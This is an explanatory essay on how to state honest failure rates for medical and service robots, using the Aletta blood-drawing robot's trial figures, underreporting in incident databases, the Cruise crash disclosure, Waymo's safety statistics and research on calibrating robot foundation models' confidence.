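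The trade would also change what hospitals owe patients. If there is less evidence about a robot when it arrives on the ward, its first patients supply some of the rest. The hospital should tell them so, for the same reason it should tell patients when a procedure is new.

### Acceptable, but how good and for whom?

Even a demanding certificate leaves out much of what a patient wants to know. A humanoid that fails to grasp a cup 100 times in 1,000 and one that fails once in 1,000 would both meet China's requirement for rigid objects. E Lei, who works on standards at the Beijing centre that led the drafting of one of the six, told the Beijing Daily that the figures are minimum requirements. Setting a minimum is a sensible way to write a standard, but a patient who hears only that the robot passed cannot tell the two robots apart.

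Like an overall failure rate, an overall pass can hide poor results for some patients. If the limit is 5 missed veins in 100, a robot passes even if it misses 2 in 100 among the 90% of patients with easy veins and 22 in 100 among the rest, because its overall rate is 4 in 100. The failure rate for the smaller group is more than four times the limit. A certifier can set a separate limit for each group, but only if it has tested enough people in each.

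FDA clearance also doesn't settle whether a patient should choose the robot. According to Surgical Robotics Technology, a trade site, clearance allows a company to sell a robot for approved uses but does not guarantee better outcomes. When the FDA compares a new robot with an older device, it does not assess whether a particular patient would do better with surgery by hand. That missing comparison matters much less for people who have no choice to make, such as a visitor in a corridor.

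### When failures go unreported

A certifier can withdraw a bad robot only if it learns of the failures. The FDA collects reports of harm and malfunctions in a public database, MAUDE. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) counted 10,624 reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, such as burnt or broken pieces of instruments falling into patients.

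These counts help identify what goes wrong but not how often, because the database does not record the total number of operations. The researchers got that total elsewhere and estimated about 83 injuries and deaths per 100,000 procedures in the later years. The true risk from the robot could be lower, because a report does not establish that the robot caused the harm, or higher, because many events are never reported.

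Some of the gaps come from the reporting rules. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, and surgeons and patients can choose whether to report. If an arm freezes and nobody is hurt, the hospital may never tell the manufacturer. *Underreporting of Robotic Surgery Complications* (Cooper, Ibrahim and colleagues) compared the database with news and court records and found serious cases that were missing or that the manufacturer had reported late. Across all devices, nearly 30% of reports miss their deadline, according to a study that Medtech Insight covered.

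Underreporting is a serious problem for the trade the FDA is considering. Imagine a fleet of robots that makes 6,000 blood draws a day. The manufacturer expects one nerve injury in 10,000 draws, or 0.6 a day, but the real rate is ten times higher, or 6 a day. If hospitals report every injury, the excess is obvious within days. If they report one in ten, the manufacturer receives 0.6 reports a day, exactly what it expected, and concludes that the robot is safe.

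A company may also know about a failure and disclose only part of it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact and tried to pull over, which was meant to be the safe response, and the car dragged her about 20 feet.

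Cruise staff who met regulators the next day knew about the dragging but did not mention it. According to an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired, they meant to rely on a video to show it, but a poor internet connection hampered the playback. California's Department of Motor Vehicles denied that Cruise had shown it the dragging, and learned of it from another government agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise had also left the dragging out of written crash reports to the federal road safety agency. In 2024 it agreed to pay that agency a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate criminal case that year, it admitted filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

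Cruise had every permit it needed, so anyone in San Francisco who trusted the permits was relying on Cruise to tell the regulator the truth. Supporters of assurance can fairly reply that the regulator took the cars off the road, which no pedestrian could have done. But it acted three weeks after the crash, and only because two agencies had shared information. A company should have to send the raw video and logs of a serious injury to more than one authority, so that nobody has to rely on the company's summary.

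### What a certifier should publish

In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that a guarantee can't replace trust, because anyone who relies on it has to trust whoever gave it. If a second guarantor vouches for the first, people have to trust the second, so adding guarantors helps only if the chain ends with someone people have good reason to trust. In her view, people need evidence that they can assess, so that they can trust those who are trustworthy and not others. She did not conclude that institutions should publish everything, since large amounts of information that nobody can check may leave people no better able to judge.

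Lift passengers have plenty of evidence that lifts are safe. They and everyone they know have taken thousands of rides, and a fatal fall would be in the news. A patient seeing a blood-drawing robot for the first time has almost no evidence that it is safe, so the certifier has to supply it.

Most of what matters could fit on one page. For an imaginary robot, the page might show that testers set a limit of 60 missed veins in 1,000 patients and the robot missed 42, while nurses missed 55 in similar patients. Of the 1,000 patients, 85 were over 80 years old, and the robot missed 9 of them. No children took part. The page would also give the software version, what has changed since the tests, and who paid for them. Testers who depend on manufacturers for work have a reason to be lenient, and the FDA is considering whether independent third parties could run some of the testing. A regulator could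 begin with a robot already in use, such as Aletta, by setting out the data behind its authorisation in this form.

The page should also show how well the reporting works. Suppose that 90 hospitals have made 200,000 draws and reported 60 nerve injuries, all from 14 hospitals. If the hospitals use the robot equally and face the same risk, about 46 would be expected to have no injuries by chance. But 76 have reported none, so some are probably missing injuries or not reporting them, and the real rate is probably higher than 60 in 200,000.

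Few patients would read any of this, which is the objection behind the lift example. But a hospital's buyer could, as could a journalist, a patients' group or the nurse who has to answer questions. IEEE 7001, a standard for transparency in autonomous systems, likewise sets separate requirements for the public and for experts such as accident investigators.

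## Whether an honest failure rate can be stated

Patients can learn a robot's failure rate only if someone can work it out. Aletta, a blood-drawing robot from the Dutch company Vitestro, is one of the easiest cases because it repeats one short task and anyone can see whether blood comes out. The FDA authorised it on 19 August 2026 for adults in outpatient settings.

The patient puts an arm into the machine and presses a button. The robot uses near-infrared light to choose where to start, then an ultrasound probe to look for a vein of suitable size, depth and direction. Doppler ultrasound, which detects blood flow, confirms that the vessel isn't an artery. If the robot finds a good vein, it inserts the needle, fills the tubes and applies a bandage. Otherwise, it leaves the arm unpricked and a phlebotomist, someone trained to draw blood, takes over. One phlebotomist may supervise up to three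 robots.

### Two success rates for one robot

Giesen and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Safety, and Patient Experience of an Autonomous Robotic Phlebotomy Device*, tested Aletta, a robot that draws blood, at three Dutch sites. The most quoted result is that the robot drew blood on the first try from 94.5% of 1,633 patients. But it had scanned 1,743 patients and found no suitable vein in 110, according to epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026), a summary for clinicians. If those 110 count as failures, the success rate was 88.5%.

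| What happened | Patients | Per 100 who sat down |
|---|---|---|
| The first needle drew blood | about 1,543 | 89 |
| The first needle failed | about 90 | 5 |
| The robot used no needle and a person took over | 110 | 6 |

The same 1,543 successes produce both rates:

$$\frac{1{,}543}{1{,}633} = 94.5\% \qquad \frac{1{,}543}{1{,}743} = 88.5\%$$

Both figures are true, but they measure different things. A woman deciding whether to queue for the robot needs to know the 88.5% success rate, because she doesn't yet know whether it will find a vein. Once it has found one, her chance of success is 94.5%. A manager planning the day's staff needs to know that 6 in 100 patients will still need a phlebotomist.

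It would be harsh to count those 6 people as failures, since the robot was right to be careful and they lost only a few minutes. But leaving them out overstates how reliable the robot is. If refusals are left out, a robot that refused 20 people in 100 and missed 2 of the other 80 would have a success rate of 97.5% and look better than Aletta, even though it would get blood from only 78 people instead of 89. The simplest honest answer is to state how many people the robot refused, how many it missed and how many it got blood from.

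Some patients care most about whether they will need a second needle, regardless of who or what inserts the first. If phlebotomists succeeded at the first attempt with 80% of the 110 patients on whom the robot made no attempt, the first needle would have worked for about 94 of every 100 patients overall. That is close to the headline rate, but it includes the phlebotomists' successes as well as the robot's.

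Sources that repeat the 94.5% sometimes drop the condition attached to it. The FDA kept it, writing that Aletta does as well as or better than trained phlebotomists "when it proceeds with a stick". Vitestro's press release (2026) gave the rate "when a suitable vein was identified" but left out the 110 patients, so readers could not tell how often the condition was not met. Dark Daily (2026), a laboratory news site, also included the condition. The Pathologist's *Robotic Phlebotomy Rivals Human Care* (2026) dropped it and wrongly presented 94.5% as the success rate "in day-to-day use".

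Both rates also leave out the patients who refused the robot. Giesen said in an interview that staff invited patients at random as they arrived and that a large majority agreed to try it. If those who refused were more nervous than the rest, or had worse veins, a hospital that made the robot its default would probably see a lower success rate than the trial did.

The FDA could define the denominator of the failure rate for every robot of this kind. MedTech Dive reports that the agency's new category covers machines that use robotics to find a vein, aim a needle or insert it, and that the agency has set testing and labelling requirements for later models. Requiring each label to show how many patients the robot turned away would make the models comparable.

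### The human comparison

Published first-needle success rates for trained American phlebotomists range from 93% to 97%, according to epocrates. The rate at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago is about 92%, Gregory Retzinger, a pathologist there, told *CAP Today* (Albert, 2025). Aletta's 94.5% looks comparable to both.

But the trial had no human arm. Giesen and colleagues compared the robot with published rates for phlebotomists, which don't exclude difficult patients in the way the robot's rate excludes the 110 with the hardest scans. Suppose, using invented numbers, that phlebotomists had drawn blood from all 1,743 patients and succeeded at the first attempt with 95% of them overall and 75% of the 110. Their rate for the other 1,633 would have been about 96%, slightly better than the robot's. Phlebotomists also hand difficult patients to colleagues, however, which may raise the published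 human rates. Only a trial in which both work on the same kinds of patients, with the same rules for counting, can settle which is better.

The problem is worse for patients with difficult veins, where the robot seems to have its clearest advantage. It succeeded with 92.7% of those who described their own veins as difficult, while phlebotomists typically manage 75% to 85%. But these are also the patients in whom the robot is most likely to find no vein. If it turned away 15 out of 100, it would draw blood at the first attempt from about 79, which is within the human range. The robot may still be the better choice for these patients, since the 15 it turned away would not be bruised by it, but comparing 92.7% with the human rate overstates its advantage.

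The FDA's own comparison may rest on better evidence. According to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah, the phase required for regulatory approval had to show that the robot was no worse than manual blood drawing. Outsiders can't check the agency's conclusion, because the clinical data it reviewed was still unpublished in August. Patient Care Online's *FDA Authorizes Aletta Robotic Blood Draw Device for Outpatient Use* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no study size, success rates or method of comparison.

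Vitestro paid for the published trial, and several of the researchers work for the company or own part of it. Giesen, who designed the trial, is Vitestro's chief medical officer. The planned American trial will have a related problem because Mayo Clinic, which is to lead it, invested in Vitestro in March 2026. These ties do not make the counts false, and a missed vein is hard to record as anything else when the patient is watching. The company has more freedom in choosing the denominator for the headline rate, and that choice changed the rate by six percentage points.

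### How much a small number of trials can show

A robot that succeeds in 4 of 5 attempts has the same 80% success rate as one that succeeds in 4,000 of 5,000, but the first robot's true rate is less certain. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a *95% confidence interval*, a range calculated so that, if they repeated the trial many times, at least 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate.

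| Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 28% to 99.5% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 66% to 90% |
| 400 of 500 | 80% | 76% to 83% |
| 4,000 of 5,000 | 80% | 79% to 81% |

The bottom of the first range is 28% because a robot with a true success rate of 28% would still succeed in at least four of five attempts about once in every 40 sets of five. That is unlikely, but five attempts can't rule it out. To make an interval about ten times narrower, a company needs about a hundred times as many attempts.

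For Aletta the interval is about 93.3% to 95.5% if the denominator is 1,633 and about 87% to 90% if it is 1,743. Chance could therefore have moved either rate by little more than a percentage point, much less than the gap between them. A robot at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai scored 94.3% in 6,255 patients who had agreed to use it, according to the review *Intelligent blood collection robot*. The original study, *Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2023), also had authors from the robot's manufacturer. The difference of 0.2 points between the two robots is well within chance. Even a difference too large to be chance would mean little unless we knew how many patients each robot turned away.

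Rates for smaller groups of patients are much less certain. In 2025 a Vitestro executive, Bob Gerberich, told Albert that Aletta succeeded with 99% of patients who said their veins were difficult. In the published trial the rate was 92.7%. The overall rate changed little, from 95% to 94.5%, but the miss rate for these patients rose from 1 in 100 to about 7 in 100. A small early sample could explain this. If there had been 70 such patients and one miss, the confidence interval would have run from 92% to almost 100%, so a later result of 92.7% would not be surprising. Telling patients "99%" without the interval would have misled them.

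Success rates from small trials can be confusing. Rutgers' *First clinical trial of an automated blood drawing and testing device* reported that an earlier American prototype had a success rate of 87% for 31 people and 97% for the 25 of them with easy veins. But 24 of 25 people would be 96% and all 25 would be 100%, so the second rate must be based on something else, perhaps needle insertions. The announcement did not explain what.

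A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation, and it assumes that the next patients will be like the last ones. Giesen argues that Aletta is likely to perform similarly elsewhere, because it did well in obese patients (97.4%), in those over 65 (93.4%) and in those with difficult veins. This is decent evidence that a different mix of patients would not change the rate much, but weaker evidence about a different hospital, whose staff may be worse at positioning an arm. If the three Dutch sites had equal numbers of patients and rates of 97%, 95% and 91.5%, the average would still be 94.5%, but the robot would miss almost three times as often at the last site as at the first. A hospital considering the robot should ask for each site's rate.

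### Harm that nobody has seen yet

About 0.6% of Aletta's draws, or roughly ten in the trial, led to a mild problem, most often faintness. No patient had a serious problem, according to JUCM's *Blood Drawing Robot Rarely Misses. Patients Seem To Like It*, but this does not show that the risk of serious harm is zero.

If the true risk per draw is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ draws without a serious event is $(1-p)^n$. The largest risk that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record is

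$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 1,633 draws it gives about 1 in 540. Mayo Clinic's main outpatient blood centre sees about 1,000 patients a day, so if robots did all the draws, a risk that high would mean nearly two serious injuries a day. That is hard to believe, but the doubt comes from general knowledge about needles and veins, not from the trial.

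More draws would quickly lower the upper limit on the rate of serious harm. Vitestro said in 2025 that its robot had done more than 6,000 draws. If none caused serious harm, and if hospitals reported every injury, the limit would be about 1 in 2,000. To rule out a risk as high as 1 in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 draws without serious harm, which a large fleet could do in a week.

Cars pose this problem on a larger scale because deaths, the most serious failures, are rare per mile. *Driving to Safety*, by the RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock (2016), calculates how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they are safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving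 day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has far more than 100 cars. Its researchers Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Waymo later reported on its website that the total had reached 127 million miles by September 2025, with 91% fewer of the most serious crashes.

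Those miles are plenty for estimating how often the cars injure people, but not how often they kill people. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average about 1.4 deaths over 127 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have none a quarter of the time. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, has long warned against drawing conclusions about deaths from so few miles. Deaths have probably fallen along with serious injuries, because the same kinds of crash cause both, but this is still an inference.

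The size of the reduction also depends on which human drivers Waymo chooses for comparison. Kusano and colleagues used crashes of human-driven cars in the same areas, on ordinary streets rather than motorways. They also raised the human injury count to allow for crashes not reported to the police. This adjustment is reasonable because Waymo has to report even minor crashes to the federal regulator, but the result depends on its accuracy. Suppose that over the same distance Waymo's cars have 20 injury crashes and human drivers have 68 that the police know of. Waymo's cars have 71% fewer crashes by that count, but 80% fewer if the real human total is 100.

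The right human benchmark for a Waymo car differs for pedestrians and passengers. Pedestrians can't choose which drivers come round the corner, and a Waymo car replaces the average driver, so the average is the right benchmark for them. Critics object that this average is a low bar because it includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic brakes. A sober driver in a new car would certainly be harder to beat, and that is the right comparison for a passenger choosing between Waymo and a careful friend.

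Crash counts can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, some of them after an update that was supposed to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software in December. No child was hurt, so parents who saw only the injury rate would have had no reason to worry.

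### Updates, helpers and untested tasks

A robot's reliability figure applies only to the version that was tested. The registry entry for Aletta's trial describes several phases during which the researchers would keep improving the technology. *Vitestro's robotic blood drawing device meets trial endpoints* (Deswal, 2024) reported 95% from the pivotal phase, and the 94.5% published two years later may therefore come from a somewhat different machine. Vitestro is also developing a next-generation device, whose reliability will have to be measured separately.

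A new record becomes useful sooner when the failure is common. If a robot misses 11 of 300 veins after an update, its miss rate is 3.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 6.5%. If the old rate was 4%, nobody can yet tell whether the update helped. A fleet that does 6,000 draws a day would know the new rate to within about half a percentage point by the following evening. Serious harm is rarer, so a useful record takes longer to build. If an update could affect how the robot moves its needle, thousands of draws without serious harm under the old software are weak evidence about the new version, and the fleet may need weeks to build a record as long. A company that updates every month might never have a long record for its current version. It would then have to rely on tests showing that the update left needle control unchanged, and tell hospitals that it was relying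 on them.

A robot's success rate also depends on the people who help it. A phlebotomist starts each of Aletta's sessions, and the robot can pause and call her if its sensors detect a problem. Suppose that in 100 draws it pauses ten times, she settles the patient's arm each time, and all ten draws then succeed. A log that counts these as ordinary successes is accurate only for patients who will get the same help. The plan for the American trial at Mayo Clinic was probably to have one supervisor for each robot, partly because staff would be busy obtaining consent. If a supervisor later looks after three robots and reaches only eight of the ten pauses in time, the success rate could fall by two points although the robot is unchanged. Manufacturers should count draws that succeeded without help separately from those that needed it. Waymo's cars can also request advice from remote staff, so their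 record depends partly on those staff.

"Success" also needs a definition, because a needle can hit the vein and still leave a tube too empty to test. The supervisor checks every tube for this reason. Red blood cells had burst in 0.3% of Aletta's samples, which can spoil a result. In either case, the patient may need another needle, which the first-needle success rate does not count.

For some patients, no failure rate can be stated. The FDA's announcement did not establish how Aletta performs in children, hospital inpatients or emergency patients. Gerberich thought the current version might suit emergency departments, and it might, but the 94.5% figure can't be used to predict how it would do with someone who is bleeding or confused. Similarly, 86% of 78 American outpatients said they would accept a robotic blood draw, but the machine in that test only scanned their arms and never used a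 needle. A hospital that uses the robot for an untested task should tell patients before they sit down that nobody knows how often it fails at that task.

### A statement for a patient

A speaker can therefore state an honest failure rate for Aletta if they include the patients it turned away and admit what the trial was too small to show. The statement below uses the published results, but the hospital, its software version and its own counts are invented. Patients may still not understand the statement.

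> This robot draws blood on its own while a phlebotomist supervises. In a Dutch trial in 2025, for every 100 adults who sat down at it, it got blood with the first needle from 89, missed in 5, and passed 6 to a person without using a needle because it found no good vein. Trained phlebotomists usually succeed the first time with 93 to 97 people in 100, but the trial did not test them on the same patients. It helps us to know if your veins are hard to find, because the robot may be more likely to pass you to a person. About 6 people in 1,000 in the trial had a mild problem, usually feeling faint. Nobody was seriously hurt, but a trial of this size could miss a serious injury that happens to 1 person in 1,000. The manufacturer paid for the trial. Since 9 November 2026, our robot has run software version 3.2, which is newer than the version in the trial. By 1 December, 400 people here had sat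 down at it. It got blood with the first needle from 352, missed in 22 and passed 26 to a person. You can have a person draw your blood instead, and the wait today is about 15 minutes.

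## Whether a robot can judge its own chance of success

The statement for Aletta's patients describes past draws. A robot could add a forecast for the arm in front of it, such as "I am 90% sure". That sentence is honest only if the robot succeeds in about 90% of the tasks to which it gives this figure. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the condition for calibrated confidence as

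$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c$$

where $C$ is the confidence the robot reports and $Y$ is 1 if it then succeeds and 0 if it fails. The condition has to hold for every value of $c$. A robot may be right about its 90% forecasts and still be far too optimistic when it says 60%.

### Checking forecasts against outcomes

One attempt can't show whether a forecast was accurate, since a robot that predicted a 90% chance of success and then failed may have been unlucky. Someone has to collect many forecasts, group the similar ones and count how often the robot succeeded in each group. The table shows these counts for 200 invented blood draws.

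| Robot's forecast | Draws | Successes | Actual success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 94 | 94% | 1 point |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 16 | 40% | 20 points |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of draws:

$$\frac{100 \times 1 + 60 \times 10 + 40 \times 20}{200} = 7.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

The robot is most overconfident about the 40 riskiest draws, the ones a nurse might want to take over, even though the average looks tolerable.

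A low calibration error is also easy to get. This robot succeeded in 152 of 200 draws, or 76%, so if it had said "76%" before every draw, its error would have been zero, but the nurse could not have used the number to choose which draws to do herself. Researchers therefore also measure *discrimination*, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. It is 80% for the robot in the table and 50% for a robot that always says 76%. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. The robot in the table scores 0.15, and the one that always says 76% scores 0.18.

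In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in simulated tasks. Quoting the average success rate for every attempt gave a calibration error of less than 2 points but no discrimination. Their own method had an error of 6 points and a discrimination of 88%. A hospital that compared the two on calibration alone would choose the robot that quotes the average, even though it cannot tell which attempts are more likely to fail.

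Good overall calibration can hide poor results for some patients, just as an overall failure rate can. A robot that forecasts a 90% chance of success for each of 100 blood draws and succeeds in 90 of them looks perfectly calibrated. But if 25 of those patients have difficult veins and the robot succeeded with only 18 of them, or 72%, its forecast was 18 percentage points too high for that group.

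### Simulating the task many times

A robot that plans with an explicit model of its surroundings can simulate a task before starting it. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) build on this with a method called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, which scores five factors: the likely outcome, the quality of the robot's planning, how well its model fits the world, how well its goals match the user's, and its past experience. So far they have worked out detailed calculations only for the first two.

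To get the outcome score, the user first sets the worst result they would accept. The robot then simulates the task many times and records each result. It calculates $U$, the average amount by which results beat the user's minimum, and $L$, the average amount by which they fall short, with a run counting as zero in whichever average does not apply to it. In its simplest form, the score is

$$I_O = \frac{U - L}{U + L}$$

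which runs from −1 (certain to fall short) to 1 (certain to do better than the minimum).

Suppose a delivery robot runs 100 simulations in which the minimum acceptable result is 0 points. It earns 50 points in 80 of them and loses 100 in the other 20. Then $U$ is 40, $L$ is 20 and the score is 0.33. The robot succeeds in 80% of the simulations, but its score is fairly low because each failure loses twice as many points as a success gains. This suits a user who cares how bad a failure would be. But the score is not a probability, so a robot that reported 0.33 as "I am 33% sure" would mislead people.

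The score can be no more accurate than the simulation. If every simulated arm has healthy skin, the robot will score itself just as highly for a patient whose skin tears easily. The factor for how well the model fits the world is meant to detect this mismatch, but it is one of the three that still lack a detailed calculation.

### An experiment with informed and random reports

An early experiment tested whether such reports help people. For *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a mostly dark map. Participants could steer, let the robot drive itself or abort the task. Debris could knock a self-driving robot off course, and a crater ended the task in failure. Participants started each task with five bonus points. They lost all five if they failed,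 three if they aborted and a tenth of a point for each move they steered by hand, so they had a reason to let a good robot drive.

Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence in reaching the goal on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants got informed reports, which the robot based on 100 simulations of the task's map. Others got reports that the software picked at random. All participants also did some tasks with no report. Separately, the researchers gave some participants a robot that drove well and others a robot that made many of its moves at random.

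Teams failed significantly less often when the robot gave informed reports than when it gave none. The effect was probably small. The paper lists its strength as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but applying the usual formula to the paper's figures gives about 0.15. People also aborted more tasks when the robot gave a report, so some tasks that would have failed may have been abandoned instead. The researchers left the random reports out of this comparison, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the reports' accuracy rather than from having any report at all.

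People reported slightly more trust in the robot's reliability and capability with informed reports, but neither difference was significant, whereas good driving raised both ratings a lot. However, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (2022), by the same researchers and also about an online navigation study, reports increased trust in its abstract, so a small effect on trust remains possible.

The reports had a clearer effect on what people did. People steered more after a report of "bad" or "very bad" confidence and left more of the driving to the robot after a better one. They also tended to follow a report whether or not it was accurate. An overconfident robot could therefore do harm, because people may leave it the tasks it will fail at.

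Conlon and colleagues' printed formula for the score contains a mistake. With their minimum of zero points, it can never give a negative result, so a robot certain to drive into a crater would have reported "fair" confidence. Participants did see informed reports of "bad" and "very bad", so the software must have used a different formula, perhaps one like Israelsen and colleagues' above.

### Reading confidence from a robot foundation model

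Many robot foundation models choose movements much as a language model chooses words. For each part of a movement, such as turning the wrist or closing the gripper, the model gives every option a probability and picks the most likely one. Zollo and Zemel measured a model's confidence by averaging the probabilities of the chosen options. If a model gave 80% to its choice for the wrist and 100% to its choice for the gripper, its confidence would be 90%. They compared the models' confidence with the results of 500 simulated attempts for each of 22 combinations of model and task set.

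Two of the four model families tended to be better calibrated on the tasks they did well, and the other two showed no clear trend. For OpenVLA, the model studied most closely, averaging its confidence over 20 rewordings of the same instruction cut the calibration error by up to about 40%.

These probabilities describe the robot's next movement, but a patient wants to know about the whole task. Calibration improved until about halfway through a task and then stalled or got worse. By the end, confidence could still be high in attempts that had already failed, because a robot that has knocked over a bottle may still have an obvious next movement. *SAFE* (2025) found that such probabilities were poor at detecting failures. In simulations with two models, their average score for telling failed attempts from successful ones was between 48% and 62%, where 50% is guessing.

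Researchers have had more success with a model's internal features, the numbers it computes as it chooses a movement. *SAFE* reports that when one model was failing, its features were similar across tasks. A small program trained on the features of successful and failed attempts reached a discrimination of 81% to 82% on familiar simulated tasks and 77% to 78% on unfamiliar ones.

Huang and colleagues use the features to measure how familiar a situation is. They assign each moment of the successful demonstrations a random string of +1s and −1s, and train a small network to predict the string from the features. Because the strings are random, the best the network can do for a situation that occurs $n$ times is to output the mean of its $n$ strings. The squared size of this mean is, on average, $1/n$ that of a single string, so a large output means that the situation was rare in the successful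 demonstrations. The researchers then use attempts with known outcomes to fit a simple curve that converts the output's size into a probability of success.

They also tried the method on a real robot arm. The table compares the method's Brier scores with those a robot would get by always quoting its success rate for the task. The scores for that robot can be calculated from the success counts.

| Task | Successes | Brier score of the self-estimate | Brier score of quoting the task's rate |
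|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

On these figures, the real robot's track record predicted success at least as well as its self-estimates on every task, although Huang and colleagues consider the self-estimates informative. The comparison slightly favours the record, because the record uses success rates known only after the trials. Still, a self-estimate is worth a patient's attention only if it predicts success better than the record does.

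### Deciding when to stop or ask for help

Even a rough warning can help if someone is ready to step in. In a simulated test by Huang and colleagues, a robot working alone succeeded in 88.7% of 300 attempts. The rate rose to 94.7% when an expert program briefly took over in the 10% of attempts that looked riskiest, but only to 89.7% when it took over in about as many attempts chosen at random. The researchers picked the risky attempts after seeing each one in full, so a robot that had to decide during the task would probably gain less. More help was not always better. When the program helped in 30% of attempts, the success rate was 92.0%.

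The robot needs a cut-off for asking, and *conformal prediction* is a way to choose one with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. The engineers first collect $n$ successful attempts and note the highest warning score in each. They sort these scores from low to high and place the cut-off at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate they will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 successes and a limit of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th score. If the next successful attempt resembles the earlier ones, its score is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it has at most a 10% chance of passing the cut-off. With only eight successes, $k$ would be 9, and no cut-off could guarantee the limit.

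A robot can use the same idea to decide when to ask a question. KnowNo, a method that Zollo and Zemel describe briefly, does this for robots that plan with a language model. The robot keeps every possible next step that scores above a calibrated cut-off. If someone asks for "the cup" and two cups remain possible, the robot asks which one.

An alarm that never sounds would meet any limit on false alarms but miss every failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets both a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum share of failures that the alarm must catch before they happen. The method tests possible cut-offs against both targets and gives none if the data can't support one. At a 10% limit on false alarms, it gave no cut-off in any of the experiment's 14 runs, and at higher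 limits it gave none in 4 to 7 of them. Such a result is useful before the robot reaches a ward, because the hospital learns that the alarm isn't good enough for the job.

### Unfamiliar tasks

All these guarantees assume that new attempts resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. Podolinsky and colleagues held back some simulated tasks to test what happens when this assumption fails. The table shows the results when they aimed for at most 20% false alarms, meaning alarms in attempts that would have succeeded.

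| Cut-off | Tasks | False alarms | Failures caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits false alarms only | Familiar | 19% | 73% |
| Limits false alarms only | Unfamiliar | 37% | 62% |
| Meets both targets | Familiar | 10% | 58% |
| Meets both targets | Unfamiliar | 16% | 37% |

The ordinary cut-off kept false alarms within the promised rate on familiar tasks, but produced nearly twice that rate on unfamiliar ones. The stricter method kept false alarms down, but on unfamiliar tasks it missed 63% of failures or caught them too late. Its figures cover only the seven runs in which it produced a cut-off.

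False alarms would be a bigger nuisance on a reliable robot than these tests suggest, because more than half of the simulated attempts failed and so most alarms were right. Suppose a blood-drawing robot fails in 50 of 1,000 draws, and its alarm has the same error rates as the ordinary cut-off had on unfamiliar tasks. The alarm would catch 31 of the 50 failures in time but also sound in about 350 of the 950 draws that were going well. A nurse who answered every alarm would find nothing wrong about nine times out of ten.

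Results on a physical arm were worse. Podolinsky and colleagues found that, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, the alarm caught 48% of failures in time on familiar tabletop tasks and 26% on unfamiliar ones. An alarm that went off at random before the robot moved would average about 20%. The real-robot figures are noisy because each run had only 12 to 14 successes for setting the cut-off, but they give little reason to rely on such an alarm in a new situation.

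*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) describes how clutter, different lighting or a reworded instruction can make a cut-off unreliable even on a familiar task. Its remedy is to include such variations when training the detector and setting the cut-off. The paper measures detectors with a score that combines the accuracy of alarms with the share of failures caught. On a real robot, the remedy raised this score from 0.41 to 0.54 for one model and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another. Treating every attempt as a failure would have scored 0.73 and 0.77. That rule benefits from the high failure rate in these tests, but it still beat the improved detector for the first model.

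Self-estimates are therefore weakest where a warning matters most, and this is hard to fix. To learn what a warning score of 0.7 means for children, somebody needs to know how often the robot failed with children at that score. Huang and colleagues got calibration errors of only 2 to 4 points in altered simulations, but they first refitted their curve with outcomes from each altered set. The robot's internal features evidently still carried information in those simulations, but converting that information into a probability required outcomes, and a robot about to treat its first child has none.

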